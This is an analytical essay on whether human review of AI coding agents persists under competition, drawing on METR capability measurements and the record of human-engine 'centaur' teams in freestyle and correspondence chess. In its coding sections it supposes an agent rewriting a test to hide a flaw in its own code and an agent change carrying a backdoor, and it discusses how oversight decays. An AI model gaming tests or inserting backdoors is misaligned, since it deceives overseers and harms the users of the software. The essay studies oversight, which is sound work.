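# Whether human oversight of coding agents lasts under competition

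## Human oversight of coding agents and the question of whether it lasts

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises software over many steps with little or no human input between them. Human oversight means watching such an agent and stopping or correcting it when necessary. People do this by approving its commands, reading its code and investigating cases that a test has flagged. The need for oversight has grown quickly. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that entered the company's codebase before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company's engineers now mostly direct and review the work.

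It is less clear how long human review will last. Review costs money and slows the work, so a company that drops it can ship sooner than a rival that keeps it. Whether companies keep paying for review depends on what reviewers still add, some of which does not show in the quality of the software.

### One task, from bug report to release

Suppose an online shop's monthly export leaves out the orders that customers placed on the last day of the month. Somebody describes the fault in an issue, which is an entry in the project's list of things to fix, and hands it to a coding agent. The agent then works roughly like this:

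1. It reads the issue and searches the codebase for the function that selects the orders. The function treats the end date as midnight at the start of that day, so everything after 00:00 on the 31st drops out.
2. It plans a fix: move the cut-off to the start of the next day, and add a test for orders on the last day.
3. It edits the files.
4. It runs the project's tests. The new test passes, but an old one fails, because its author had copied the wrong total into it as the expected answer. The agent has to decide whether the code or the test is at fault. It rewrites the test.
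5. It proposes the change, a set of edits that programmers also call a pull request, with a short description. Once a person or a program accepts the change, it merges into the shared code, and the next release carries it to customers.

A person can step in at any of these points by writing a narrower issue, reading the plan before editing starts, refusing a command, halting the run, rejecting the change, holding back the release, or undoing it afterwards. Step 4 deserves the most attention because, although the agent was right to rewrite the test here, an agent that rewrites a test to hide a mistake in its own code also leaves an altered test and passing results. Only someone who knows what the export should contain can tell the two cases apart.

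### From approving every command to auditing afterwards

The closest form of oversight is per-action approval, in which the agent waits for a person's permission before each command or edit. This can stop a destructive command before it runs. But it also produces many small requests, perhaps a dozen or more for the shop's three-line fix, and a reviewer who sees one edit at a time can easily miss a fault spread over several harmless-looking edits.

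Under change review, the agent works without interruption up to step 5, and a person examines the finished change before it enters the product. Programmers reviewed each other's work this way long before agents existed. The reviewer sees the whole change but cannot influence what the agent does while working.

Review by exception, in which a person examines only what the agent, a test or another program flags, is looser still. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, uses something close to it on its own measurements. Testing one model takes about a thousand agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how language models, keyword searches and staff pick out the runs in which the agent may have earned its score by a trick, and several human reviewers check those. The method depends on how many problems the flagging catches. Anthropic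 has an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change, and the company estimates from past records that this would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai service. This is a useful addition to human review, but if people read only what the program flagged, the other two thirds would have reached customers without a person reading them.

The last form of oversight is audit after release, in which people sample finished work or trace an incident back to its cause. This may well be enough for the shop's export, since an accountant notices the gap and someone repairs it next month. But when code moves money or deletes records, even the first failure may do serious damage.

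None of these forms guarantees that anybody is really supervising. Oversight is meaningful when the person has the information, skill, time and authority to stop or correct the work, and does so when needed. For the shop's fix, the reviewer has to see the rewritten test and not just the agent's summary of it, understand how the program stores dates, have more than half a minute to review the change, and be able to refuse the merge even when a manager wants the release out. One condition cannot make up for another. A senior engineer who has the information, skill and authority but must clear forty changes before lunch will approve them more or less unread.

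### What a reviewer adds to the product

Researchers who study people working with AI use two measures that are easy to confuse. Let *H* be the score of the human working alone, *A* the score of the AI alone, and *T* the score of the two together. Then:

augmentation = *T* − *H*

synergy = *T* − max(*H*, *A*)

A human can use augmentation to judge whether the tool is worth using, while an employer can use synergy to judge whether the human is worth keeping on that task, at least if only the product matters. One can be positive while the other is negative. In the invented example below, a reviewer checks an agent's fixes for 100 bugs, breaks 10% of the correct fixes by changing them, and repairs 30% of the faulty ones. Both columns use these same rates and differ only in the agent.

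| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 50 | 50 |
| Agent alone | 50 | 90 |
| Sound fixes spoiled | 5 | 9 |
| Faulty fixes repaired | 15 | 3 |
| Team | 60 | 84 |
| Augmentation | +10 | +34 |
| Synergy | +10 | −6 |

With the stronger agent, the human gains far more from the partnership than before, but the agent would do better alone. If the agent is right with probability *a*, and the reviewer spoils a share *s* of sound changes and repairs a share *c* of faulty ones, the team's success rate is *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. Review therefore improves on the agent alone only when *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The reviewer in the table has a *c*/*s* ratio of three, but the ratio must exceed nine when the agent is right 90% of the time, and 99 when it is right 99% of the time.

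Real reviewers adapt. They may learn to leave good work alone, which lowers *s*, while the faults that remain in a better agent's work are probably harder to spot, which lowers *c*. Still, a study that reports only that people did better with AI has measured augmentation, not synergy. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) make this complaint about the research they mapped in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of 84 groups of chess studies. Chess matters to the argument because centaurs, teams of a human and one or more chess programs, have played against programs playing alone. In other fields, a meta-analysis of experiments with human-AI combinations found augmentation but not synergy on average.

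### How good the agents were in November 2026

The value of *a* depends heavily on the task. The usual yardstick is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

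*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the horizon.

In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in an earlier trend. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried the same tasks. METR needed the new tasks because its older set was unreliable for horizons above 16 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged that set in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more.

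A 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent runs unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks of about that length, the agent always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor who could tell in advance which group a task belonged to would have much less of the agent's work to read.

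The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

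A bigger problem for deciding how closely to supervise agents is that METR's older tasks, like most benchmark tasks, are self-contained, precisely specified and can be scored by a program, while everyday work is messier. OpenAI's estimated success rates for its own research tasks, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), are much lower. In October 2026, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Estimates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success and found that projections from benchmark scores were 33 times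 as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as in Google's. The exact multiples deserve some caution because the comparison converts a general capability index into METR's units, but other evidence points in the same direction. When Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the group's standard for an employee.

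Models are also weak at judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the results useful. So the same engineer may meet cases from both columns of the table in one day. The reviewer may have little to add to the product when a fix is well specified and has good tests, but still has plenty to add when a task is half-specified and the system is unfamiliar, though OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

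### A check that does not rest on trusting the agent

A reviewer can improve the software and also provide a check that works even if the agent can't be trusted. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes in a year, one of which contains a backdoor, a hidden way into the system. A reviewer catches the backdoor but spoils 20 sound changes. The team then gets 19 fewer changes right than the agent would alone, a synergy of −0.19 percentage points. Judged by average quality, the reviewer should be removed. Yet catching the backdoor may be worth more than all the other changes combined, and an average that counts every change equally doesn't reflect that.

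The statistics that might justify dropping the reviewer rely on the same check. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, and says that another instance of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. This is a reasonable way to grade a very large number of sessions, but if the agent and the judge share a blind spot, the resulting errors count as successes and raise the reported rate unnoticed. To catch these errors, someone outside the process has to check a sample of the sessions.

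The outsider need not always be a person reading code. A model from another developer, a test suite that the agent cannot edit, or a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification can each fail for different reasons than the agent does, and together they may catch more than a tired engineer. They reduce the human part a good deal, but somebody still has to decide what the tests and the specification should require. The shop's old test, with the wrong total written into it, is a small example of getting that wrong. But a human check has value only where the human could catch the fault, so a reviewer who cannot follow the code neither improves the product nor provides a check.

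### What would count as persistence, and as collapse

Oversight persists if people keep meaningful control of the agents' work even when removing those people would save money. A team that moves from approving commands to reviewing changes has loosened its oversight without giving it up, provided the four conditions still hold for the reviewers and they still stop bad changes. Oversight can also move to a higher level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who run several agents at once, while people set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to deploy a system. Whether that control is meaningful depends on how much those people can find out about the agents' work.

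Oversight collapses most obviously when agents merge and release code that no person examines before or after. It also collapses, less obviously, when a reviewer remains in place but approves everything. In the table's terms, *c* and *s* are then both zero, and the team scores 90, the same as the agent alone. Synergy is therefore zero, compared with −6 for the diligent reviewer. A company that watches only product quality and speed would see the decay of its oversight as an improvement and have no reason to look further until something expensive went wrong.

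A company cannot tell from approval rates alone whether its reviewers are still checking the agent's work. A 99% approval rate could come from an excellent agent with an alert reviewer, or from a mediocre agent with a reviewer who stopped reading months ago. An alert reviewer approves faulty changes less often than sound ones. If a reviewer approves both at the same rate, an approval gives no information about the code. A company can measure how often a reviewer approves faulty changes by planting known faults among the agent's changes and counting how many the reviewer stops.

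## Freestyle chess: human-computer teams against engines playing alone

Games between human-computer teams (centaurs) and chess programs (engines) measure synergy directly, because each ends in a win, a draw or a loss and nobody has to judge the quality of the work. Most of the results come from freestyle tournaments, in which each side may use any mix of people and engines.

Chess players compare strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

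1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player with a 40-point rating lead is therefore expected to score 56%, and one with a 100-point lead 64%. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) places regular club players between 1200 and 1800 and typical grandmasters at 2500 or more.

### From León to the last PAL/CSS tournament, 1998–2008

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where each man used a PC running the software of his choice. In an essay quoted in MetaFilter's *On the rapid proliferation of powerful chess software* (2010), Kasparov recalled hoping that the match would produce the highest level of chess ever played. He had earlier beaten Topalov 4–0, but this match ended 3–3. *Chess AI Implications Other Fields* attributes the change to the computers cancelling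 out his tactical advantage, though six games are too few to establish that. Both men had engines, so the match did not test whether a human-computer team beats an engine playing alone.

Freestyle chess tournaments allowed human-computer teams to compete against engines playing alone. Chess sites normally try to prevent computer help, but in 2005 Playchess.com hosted a tournament that anyone could enter with other players or computers as teammates, according to the excerpt from Kasparov's essay in Hear Ye!'s *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). It was one of eight PAL/CSS tournaments, named after their sponsors, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele*. Two amateurs rated 1685 and 1398 won it using three computers. Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a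 strong human with a machine and a worse process. *AI in Chess* (2026) quotes his conclusion in full.

The amateurs' win is weak evidence for that often-quoted remark. It was one tournament, three computers are an advantage in themselves, and "better process" can easily become a name for whatever the winners did. The series as a whole is better evidence. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014), Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who later directed the 2014 event, reviews the series and answers "yes, but..." to the question of whether centaurs were really better. Centaurs did better overall, though engines had some spectacular successes. The centaurs' lead was larger in all-play-all events, where they could prepare for each opponent, than in open tournaments, where pairings were announced at short notice. Engines also drew many games, especially with White.

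### Judging the moves instead of the results

Results depend partly on pairings and luck, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, examined the moves. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he ran the games of all eight tournaments through the engine Stockfish 4 and compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. He used three measures: how often a player chose the move Stockfish rated best, how much the player's moves worsened their position on average by Stockfish's evaluation, and the same average scaled to how lopsided the position was. The scaling matters because humans make larger errors once one side is ahead, and engines do so only slightly less.

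Freestyle teams took 42 of the top 50 places and 85 of the top 100 when ranked by agreement with Stockfish, but just under half of the top places when ranked by either measure of error. The engines ranked well on error because of their games in matches run by CEGT, a group that holds long matches between programs. CEGT gave each engine two hours for its first 40 moves, while a freestyle team had 60 to 90 minutes for the game plus 15 or 30 seconds a move, so some of the difference may come from thinking time.

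Regan also notes that his analysis rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, less time than the players had, though he argues that a weaker judge can still compare overall quality. An earlier version of the study used the engine Rybka 3 as judge, which could have favoured the many freestyle teams that played with older versions of Rybka, so he switched to Stockfish.

Players also agree with the judging engine more often in forcing positions, where only one move avoids disaster or keeps an advantage, because any competent player tends to find that move. Regan and colleagues found that freestyle games were more forcing than engine games. Their model predicted that a player rated 2500 would match the engine's first choice 54.5% of the time in the freestyle finals of 2007–08, but 50.0% of the time in engine games of that period. Agreement with the engine, the measure on which freestyle teams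 did best, therefore probably overstated how well they played.

The same paper estimates ratings with a model that allows for how forcing the positions are. The ranges are two standard errors either way.

| | All moves | Moves up to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 (3078–3133) | 3112 (3084–3141) |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 (2954–3016) | 3056 (3023–3088) |
| Engines alone, late 2013 | 3083 (3062–3105) | 3096 (3072–3120) |

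Games between engines lasted much longer than freestyle games, and leaving out all moves after move 60 cuts the freestyle teams' lead from 121 rating points to 56. These estimates still relied on Rybka 3 to evaluate the moves. The freestyle teams of 2007–08 probably played better than the engines of the time, since the results and the ratings agree, but the size of their lead depends heavily on which moves are counted.

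### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

The next large test came six years later, from February to April 2014, when 30 invited participants played each other once on the InfinityChess server for $20,000 in prizes. Before each round they could play as centaurs or let an engine play automatically. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel tallied the 96 games between centaurs and engines playing alone. The table shows the centaurs' results in those games, with the draws by colour calculated from his totals.

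| | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |
| Centaur had White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Centaur had Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Against Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Against the private engine Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Against Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Against Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

The centaurs led 53.5 to 42.5, a lead of about 40 rating points. If the games are independent, the 95% range is roughly −3 to +84, which barely includes zero, so the lead could be due to chance. The centaurs also had White more often, and adjusting for that reduces their lead to about 31 points.

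Twenty of the 24 wins came with White. Nickel concludes that centaurs mostly exploited opening advantages, and that their superiority almost disappeared without one. The centaurs only broke even against Cryptic, which two participants from Abu Dhabi ran on machines with far more processor cores than most of the field had. The hardware or a better program may explain that result, but their effects can't be separated because the two always came together.

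Players were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Nine participants usually played as centaurs but left the game to an engine when they had other obligations. The engines also used opening books, which are files of moves and replies that people had prepared beforehand. The tally therefore compares having a human present during the game with having only the human's preparation.

Anson Williams and his team won with 20.5 points from 29 games, a point ahead of Alvin Alcala, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Those final standings don't separate centaur games from engine games, so the comparison is based on the first 18 rounds. In a preliminary look at the moves, Regan and colleagues found that humans still made the games more forcing, but possibly without the gain in quality they had found for 2007–08.

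*Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014) lists games in which mouse slips, mistaken inputs or engine bugs changed the result, and removes them before comparing players. Engine testers also exclude games that crash. But mouse slips and mistaken inputs should count when judging whether a human improves a team's results, because an engine playing alone doesn't make them.

### How a weaker player can help a stronger engine

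By 2014 any good engine would have easily beaten any of the humans on these teams in an ordinary game. The humans could still help by steering the game toward certain kinds of positions and choosing which lines the engine analyzed.

Opening choice is the clearest case. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014) describes how Alcala exploited the predictability of engines against Akhtar, an entry that played automatically. Another player, Takker, had already beaten Akhtar in round 5 with the French Defence. Alcala chose the same opening and locked the centre with his third move, because he thought engines handled such pawn structures badly. Akhtar departed from the earlier game at move 15, but the plan still worked, and Alcala did not need to calculate better than Akhtar. He gave up a pawn, spent more than 20 moves improving his pieces, and broke through on the king's side at move 45.

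Williams's team had a specialist for this work, the data analyst Nelson Hernandez. He merged millions of computer games with strong human games into a collection that he told Optum he considered better than any commercial product.

A human can also choose between moves suggested by different engines. Of 21 participants who told Nickel what they used, 18 named Stockfish, 14 Houdini and 12 Komodo. Players typically valued Stockfish for depth of calculation, Houdini for balanced positional play and Komodo for endgames. When two engines suggest different moves, the human knows that the position deserves more time. Comparing engines mattered less between 2007 and 2010, when Rybka was much stronger than the others.

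A round 9 game between Takker and Erdogan Günes shows how a human can help an engine by directing its search, although Günes failed to do so. Playing Black, he had a winning queen check at move 34. The engines rated it as roughly a draw because the win depended on a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later. Günes trusted them and chose an equal endgame. In later tests, Houdini took 80 minutes just to rank the check first, and Stockfish took three minutes. But when the check and the obvious next few moves were entered by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. Günes had spent three and a half minutes on his move, so a player who suspected the check was strong could have confirmed it in that time without seeing the sacrifice himself.

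Human involvement also slows play, because operating several programs takes time and players on a team have to coordinate. An engine playing alone replies immediately from its opening book, gaining 15 seconds with each move under the 2014 rules, and keeps calculating during the opponent's turn. Sometimes it finds a key move because nobody has interrupted its search.

### Knowing which adviser to trust

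None of this helps much unless the human can tell when the engine is wrong. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) isolated that skill in a simulation. They paired Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a person rated 1900, with Leela, an engine that had learned only by playing itself. When the two suggested different moves, a third program, the manager, picked one. Each version of the team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, with a draw again worth half a point.

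When the partners were nearly equal in strength, Maia scored 0.40 alone and Leela 0.35. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team scored at most 0.50, though the same engine would have scored 0.94 choosing its own moves. This is probably because the engine judged each suggested move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, and so approved moves that Maia and Leela could not follow up. Another manager had much less chess knowledge but had learned more about its partners from the results of the team's games. It scored 0.54 without ever seeing the suggested moves.

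Shoresh and Loewenstein also built an "oracle", which simulated how the game would continue after each suggestion before choosing. It scored 0.80. No player could use it in a real game, because it requires knowing exactly how the opponent will reply, but its score shows how much the other managers missed. The researchers then paired Maia with increasingly strong versions of Leela. Both realistic managers still beat the first of these versions playing alone, but neither beat either of the two strongest. The oracle still produced large gains while rarely overruling the stronger partner. The weaker partner's suggestions could therefore still improve play, but only in a few important positions that were hard to recognise. A reviewer faces the same difficulty when an agent is right 99% of the time.

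The simulation contained no people, and real centaurs did more than choose between two moves. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players through ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. In ordinary games, a player rated 183 points higher (one standard deviation) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, the player's own rating made practically no difference. Players did differ in their skill at centaur chess, but this skill was unrelated to their skill at ordinary chess. Earlier centaur results predicted later ones, and a one-standard-deviation increase in centaur skill raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points.

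Krakowski and colleagues' explanation is that strong engines are cheap and anyone can download one, so the ability to find good moves is no longer scarce, but players still differ in how well they choose, tune and question their engines. That fits the amateurs' win in 2005. The study doesn't show what good centaurs do, because the researchers measured skill from results and didn't watch the players work. The sample is also fairly small, at 905 centaur games, and the players were volunteers with an average rating a little above 1800.

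Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that picking the right adviser takes at least some knowledge of chess. In the simulation, the manager that had learned from results gave more weight to pieces under attack, although nobody had taught it how pieces move. Everyone in the sample was a member of the international chess federation, so the results do not show that a centaur can do without knowledge of the game.

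### The Ultimate Challenge of 2017

InfinityChess offered another $20,000 in 2017, for its Ultimate Challenge tournament. By then the centaurs' advantage was hard to detect. The available breakdown, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* (Ozymandias, 2017), is a participant's own count of the results after about 20 rounds. It should be read with some caution, because he corrected eight cases in which the tournament's database had the wrong type of player and changed some results that he thought had been decided by slips or lost connections. He also says that the organiser responded to his corrections by deleting all the centaur labels.

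Among entries with at least ten games, two engines lead the recount with ratings of 2600 and 2594, followed by four centaurs (human-computer teams) rated between 2589 and 2578. The top ten includes six engines and four centaurs, which is close to the expected split for a field with about one-third centaurs. The best engine, Zor, won three games and drew 17, while the best centaur won two and drew 18. Zor was also lucky in its opponents. Two of them were more than 200 points weaker, and the second repeated the first's losing line up to move 26.

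Draws made small differences in strength almost impossible to measure. Ozymandias puts the draw rate at 89%. At that rate, a side that wins every decisive game scores only 55.5%, a lead of 38 Elo points. Detecting a true centaur advantage of ten points would take more than 500 games between centaurs and engines, and the whole tournament had 781 games of all kinds. Engines playing each other had the same problem by the end of 2014, when only 11 of the 64 games in one championship final had a winner, as Regan notes in *The New Chess World Champion*. Correspondence players, who also use engines, were starting to have it too.

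The sources of the centaurs' advantage in 2014 had also weakened. Thomas Zipproth, who maintained an opening book called Cerebellum, wrote in the tournament's forum discussion, *$20,000 ICUC*, that for about a year and a half he had been able to fix practically any problem opening by adding more computer analysis. He thought most wins in the tournament came from errors in opening books or from games against a small group of weak entrants. If centaurs had mainly been winning because of better openings, improved books would remove most of their advantage even if their judgment had not worsened.

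Not every player agreed. Jef Kaan said he did better as a centaur because he could use his own opening analysis and, at critical moments, pick the engine move he felt would lead to an attack. Ozymandias looked at Kaan's wins and attributed much of his success to his opponents' poor opening moves. He accepted that a centaur played better than an engine alone, but thought the difference was now so small that the choice was more about style than strength.

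### When the advantage ended

*The Rise and Fall of the Centaur* (2026) dates the end of the centaur era to around 2013 and ranks the engine alone above the centaur from about 2014. The essayist Gwern, quoted by avturchin (2018) in *Gwern about centaurs*, thought the era had "lasted barely a decade" and that the human would soon be a net liability.

The case that centaurs had lost their lead by 2013 relies on a comparison by Regan and colleagues between the engines of 2013 and centaurs who used the engines of 2007–08. They concluded that the centaurs' lead "does not survive to today". Engines had gained about 98 points in between, nearly as much as the human had seemed to add, so a 2013 engine was almost as good as a centaur from 2007–08. But a centaur in 2013 would also have had the newer engine. When centaurs played engines of their own time in spring 2014, they came out slightly ahead.

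The tournament results fit a gradual decline in the centaurs' advantage better than a sudden end at a fixed date. Centaurs were clearly ahead between 2005 and 2008, probably still a little ahead in early 2014, and not measurably ahead in 2017. None of these events shows centaurs as a group doing worse than engines, as they would if the human were a liability. They quite plausibly would today, given human slips and lost time and how much stronger engines have become. Stockfish, for example, regained the engine championship in 2020 with a neural network added. But direct tests after 2017 are scarce, and InfinityChess, which hosted both of the later tournaments, has since suspended its server. The claim that a human now makes a chess engine worse therefore rests mostly on how strong engines are, with very little evidence from games between centaurs and engines.

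## Correspondence chess, and what the chess record can show about software

Freestyle players had about an hour for most of a game, which left little time to question an engine's move, whereas correspondence players have days. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs the correspondence world championship. In its *World Championship 29 Final*, which began in 2015, each player had 50 days for every ten moves, plus 45 days of leave a year. ICCF (2026) requires every event it rates to allow computers, so practically every strong player is a centaur.

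A world championship final normally has 17 players. Each plays the other 16 at once, for a total of 136 games over two or three years. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd final, describes using two servers that evaluated nearly 100 million positions a second. These games are a good place to check whether a person with plenty of time can still improve on a strong engine.

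### Draws in the world championship finals

The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) lists the results of the first 32 finals. The shares below are calculated from its game counts because several of its percentages contain misprints. The figures for the last two finals come from two reports by Tani, the ICCF official in charge of those finals, both titled *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025, 2026).

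| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 74 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–12 | 136 | 101 | 74% |
| 27th | 2011–14 | 136 | 120 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 93% |
| 34th, to August 2026 | 2024– | about 57 of 105 | all | 100% |

Draws made up less than half of the games in every final before the 16th and more than half in every final since. Engines, game databases and endgame tables all improved over that time, so the counts can't show how much each contributed to the increase.

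The dip in the draw rate in the 32nd final came mostly from one player, who lost 13 of his 16 games. In the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, someone who ran a couple of these games through Stockfish reported that the final positions were even, so he probably ran out of time or stopped playing. Among the other 16 players, 116 of 120 games (97%) were draws.

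Every game played to a finish in the 33rd final was drawn. The only ten decisive results came from the death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion, in December 2023. The ten opponents who had not yet finished their games against him each received a win and shared the title, while the six who had already drawn with him missed out. ICCF has since changed the rule, and adjudicators now usually decide a dead player's unfinished games from the position.

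For the 34th final, ICCF could find only 15 qualified players willing to take part. By August 2026 they had finished 54% of their games, all draws. A win may still come, because games that end early are more likely to be draws than games the players fight out. But draws are also common below the finals. In *Correspondence Chess*, Nickel (2015) counted 82% draws in 1,512 games from recent finals and the candidates' tournaments that lead to them. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) put the figure at around 98% in many tournaments.

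### How human ideas stopped winning

Edwards won several games on the way to the title with ideas that engines had missed. In 2017, against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, he played a bishop move on move 12 that seemed to lose a knight. Engines rated it badly even after days of analysis. But four moves later White can sacrifice the bishop and win by force, and when Edwards entered the position after the sacrifice, the engine confirmed the win. He had written a book about that type of sacrifice, so he knew what to look for. Günes could have found his winning check in the same way in 2014.

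Edwards gives another example in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). In a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, he reached a position from a published opening guide. The guide and the engines of the time recommended castling, which wins a pawn but leads to an endgame Black can hold by blocking the dark squares. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an endgame he could win.

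By the final, which began in 2020, this had become much harder. Edwards blames the arrival of engines with neural networks. Against Sergey Osipov, he had a four-step plan to force one of Black's pawns down to b3, after which he expected to win by regrouping his pieces and doubling his rooks on the g-file. He needed 37 moves to bring the pawn to b5. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

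Edwards won two games in the final, one against the player who lost 13 times and the other because of a clerical error. A sceptic in the forum thread *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American* noted that all his other games were draws. Four players finished level on nine points. Edwards took the title on tie-break by a quarter of a point, because his opponent in the clerical-error game had finished half a point higher than the players Edwards's rivals had beaten.

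Edwards is more optimistic about the human role in some places than in others. In the magazine article he denies that the best computers simply won, and insists that players cannot leave the choice of moves to the machine. On the podcast Back in America he names long games with fixed pawn structures as a place where people still outplay engines. But the wins he cites are from games that started in 2017 or earlier, or have no date, and the one attempt from the final that he describes in detail ended in a draw. He also attributes the Russian team's poor result in the Correspondence Olympiad mainly to sanctions that cut its players off from powerful computers. If he is right, better hardware still gave players an advantage at a time when human ideas rarely did.

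### What the draws leave open

The draw rates show that the players in a final can no longer outdo each other, but not whether an engine playing alone would do as well, because no engine entered alone. The humans may add nothing, or they may all add about the same amount. Edwards challenges anyone who thinks a laptop running Stockfish could draw with correspondence masters to prove it.

In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) joked that 17 versions of Stockfish were playing. Another forum member, Uri Blass, replied that he believed every player checked every planned move with Stockfish, but he would be surprised if every move was Stockfish's own choice, since many different moves are good enough to draw. If he is right, the players still make choices that no longer affect the score.

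Chess also limits how far better play can raise a player's score. With best play on both sides the game is probably a draw, although *The future of chess*, an editorial in the journal of the International Computer Games Association, treats the question of solving chess as open. If it is a draw, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who avoids losing mistakes. If each side made a losing mistake in one game out of 60, the draw rate would be about 97%, roughly that of the 32nd final excluding the last-placed player's games. A human who prevented half of one side's losing mistakes would be making a large contribution, but would raise that side's expected score only from 50% to 50.4%. It would take about 1,400 games, more than ten finals' worth, to tell this gain apart from luck.

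Organisers can bring back decisive games by starting them from risky, unbalanced openings. The leading engine championship does this to avoid draws, as The Spectator Australia explains. ICCF now has a similar event, and one of its players, Harvey Williamson, wrote in Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) that 99% of the games would not be draws. Nickel is organising a trial of a different remedy, a scoring system that gives three points to a player who ends a drawn game with more material and one to the opponent. Either event could show differences between players that ordinary scoring hides, but a test of synergy would also need engines entered on their own.

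### Amodei's "centaur phase" and the replies to it

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared programming to chess. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he said on a podcast that an engineer working with an AI currently outperforms either alone, but that this phase may be "very brief". He argued that 15 to 20 years ago a human checking an engine's moves could beat any human or engine playing alone, but that engines alone have since become better than such pairs. Axios, in *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley*, took him to mean that the phase may last only a few years.

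His dates match the freestyle results, but those show engines only drawing level with centaurs. Even so, a company that cares only about the product may have reason to remove a reviewer before synergy turns negative, because a reviewer who adds nothing measurable still costs a salary.

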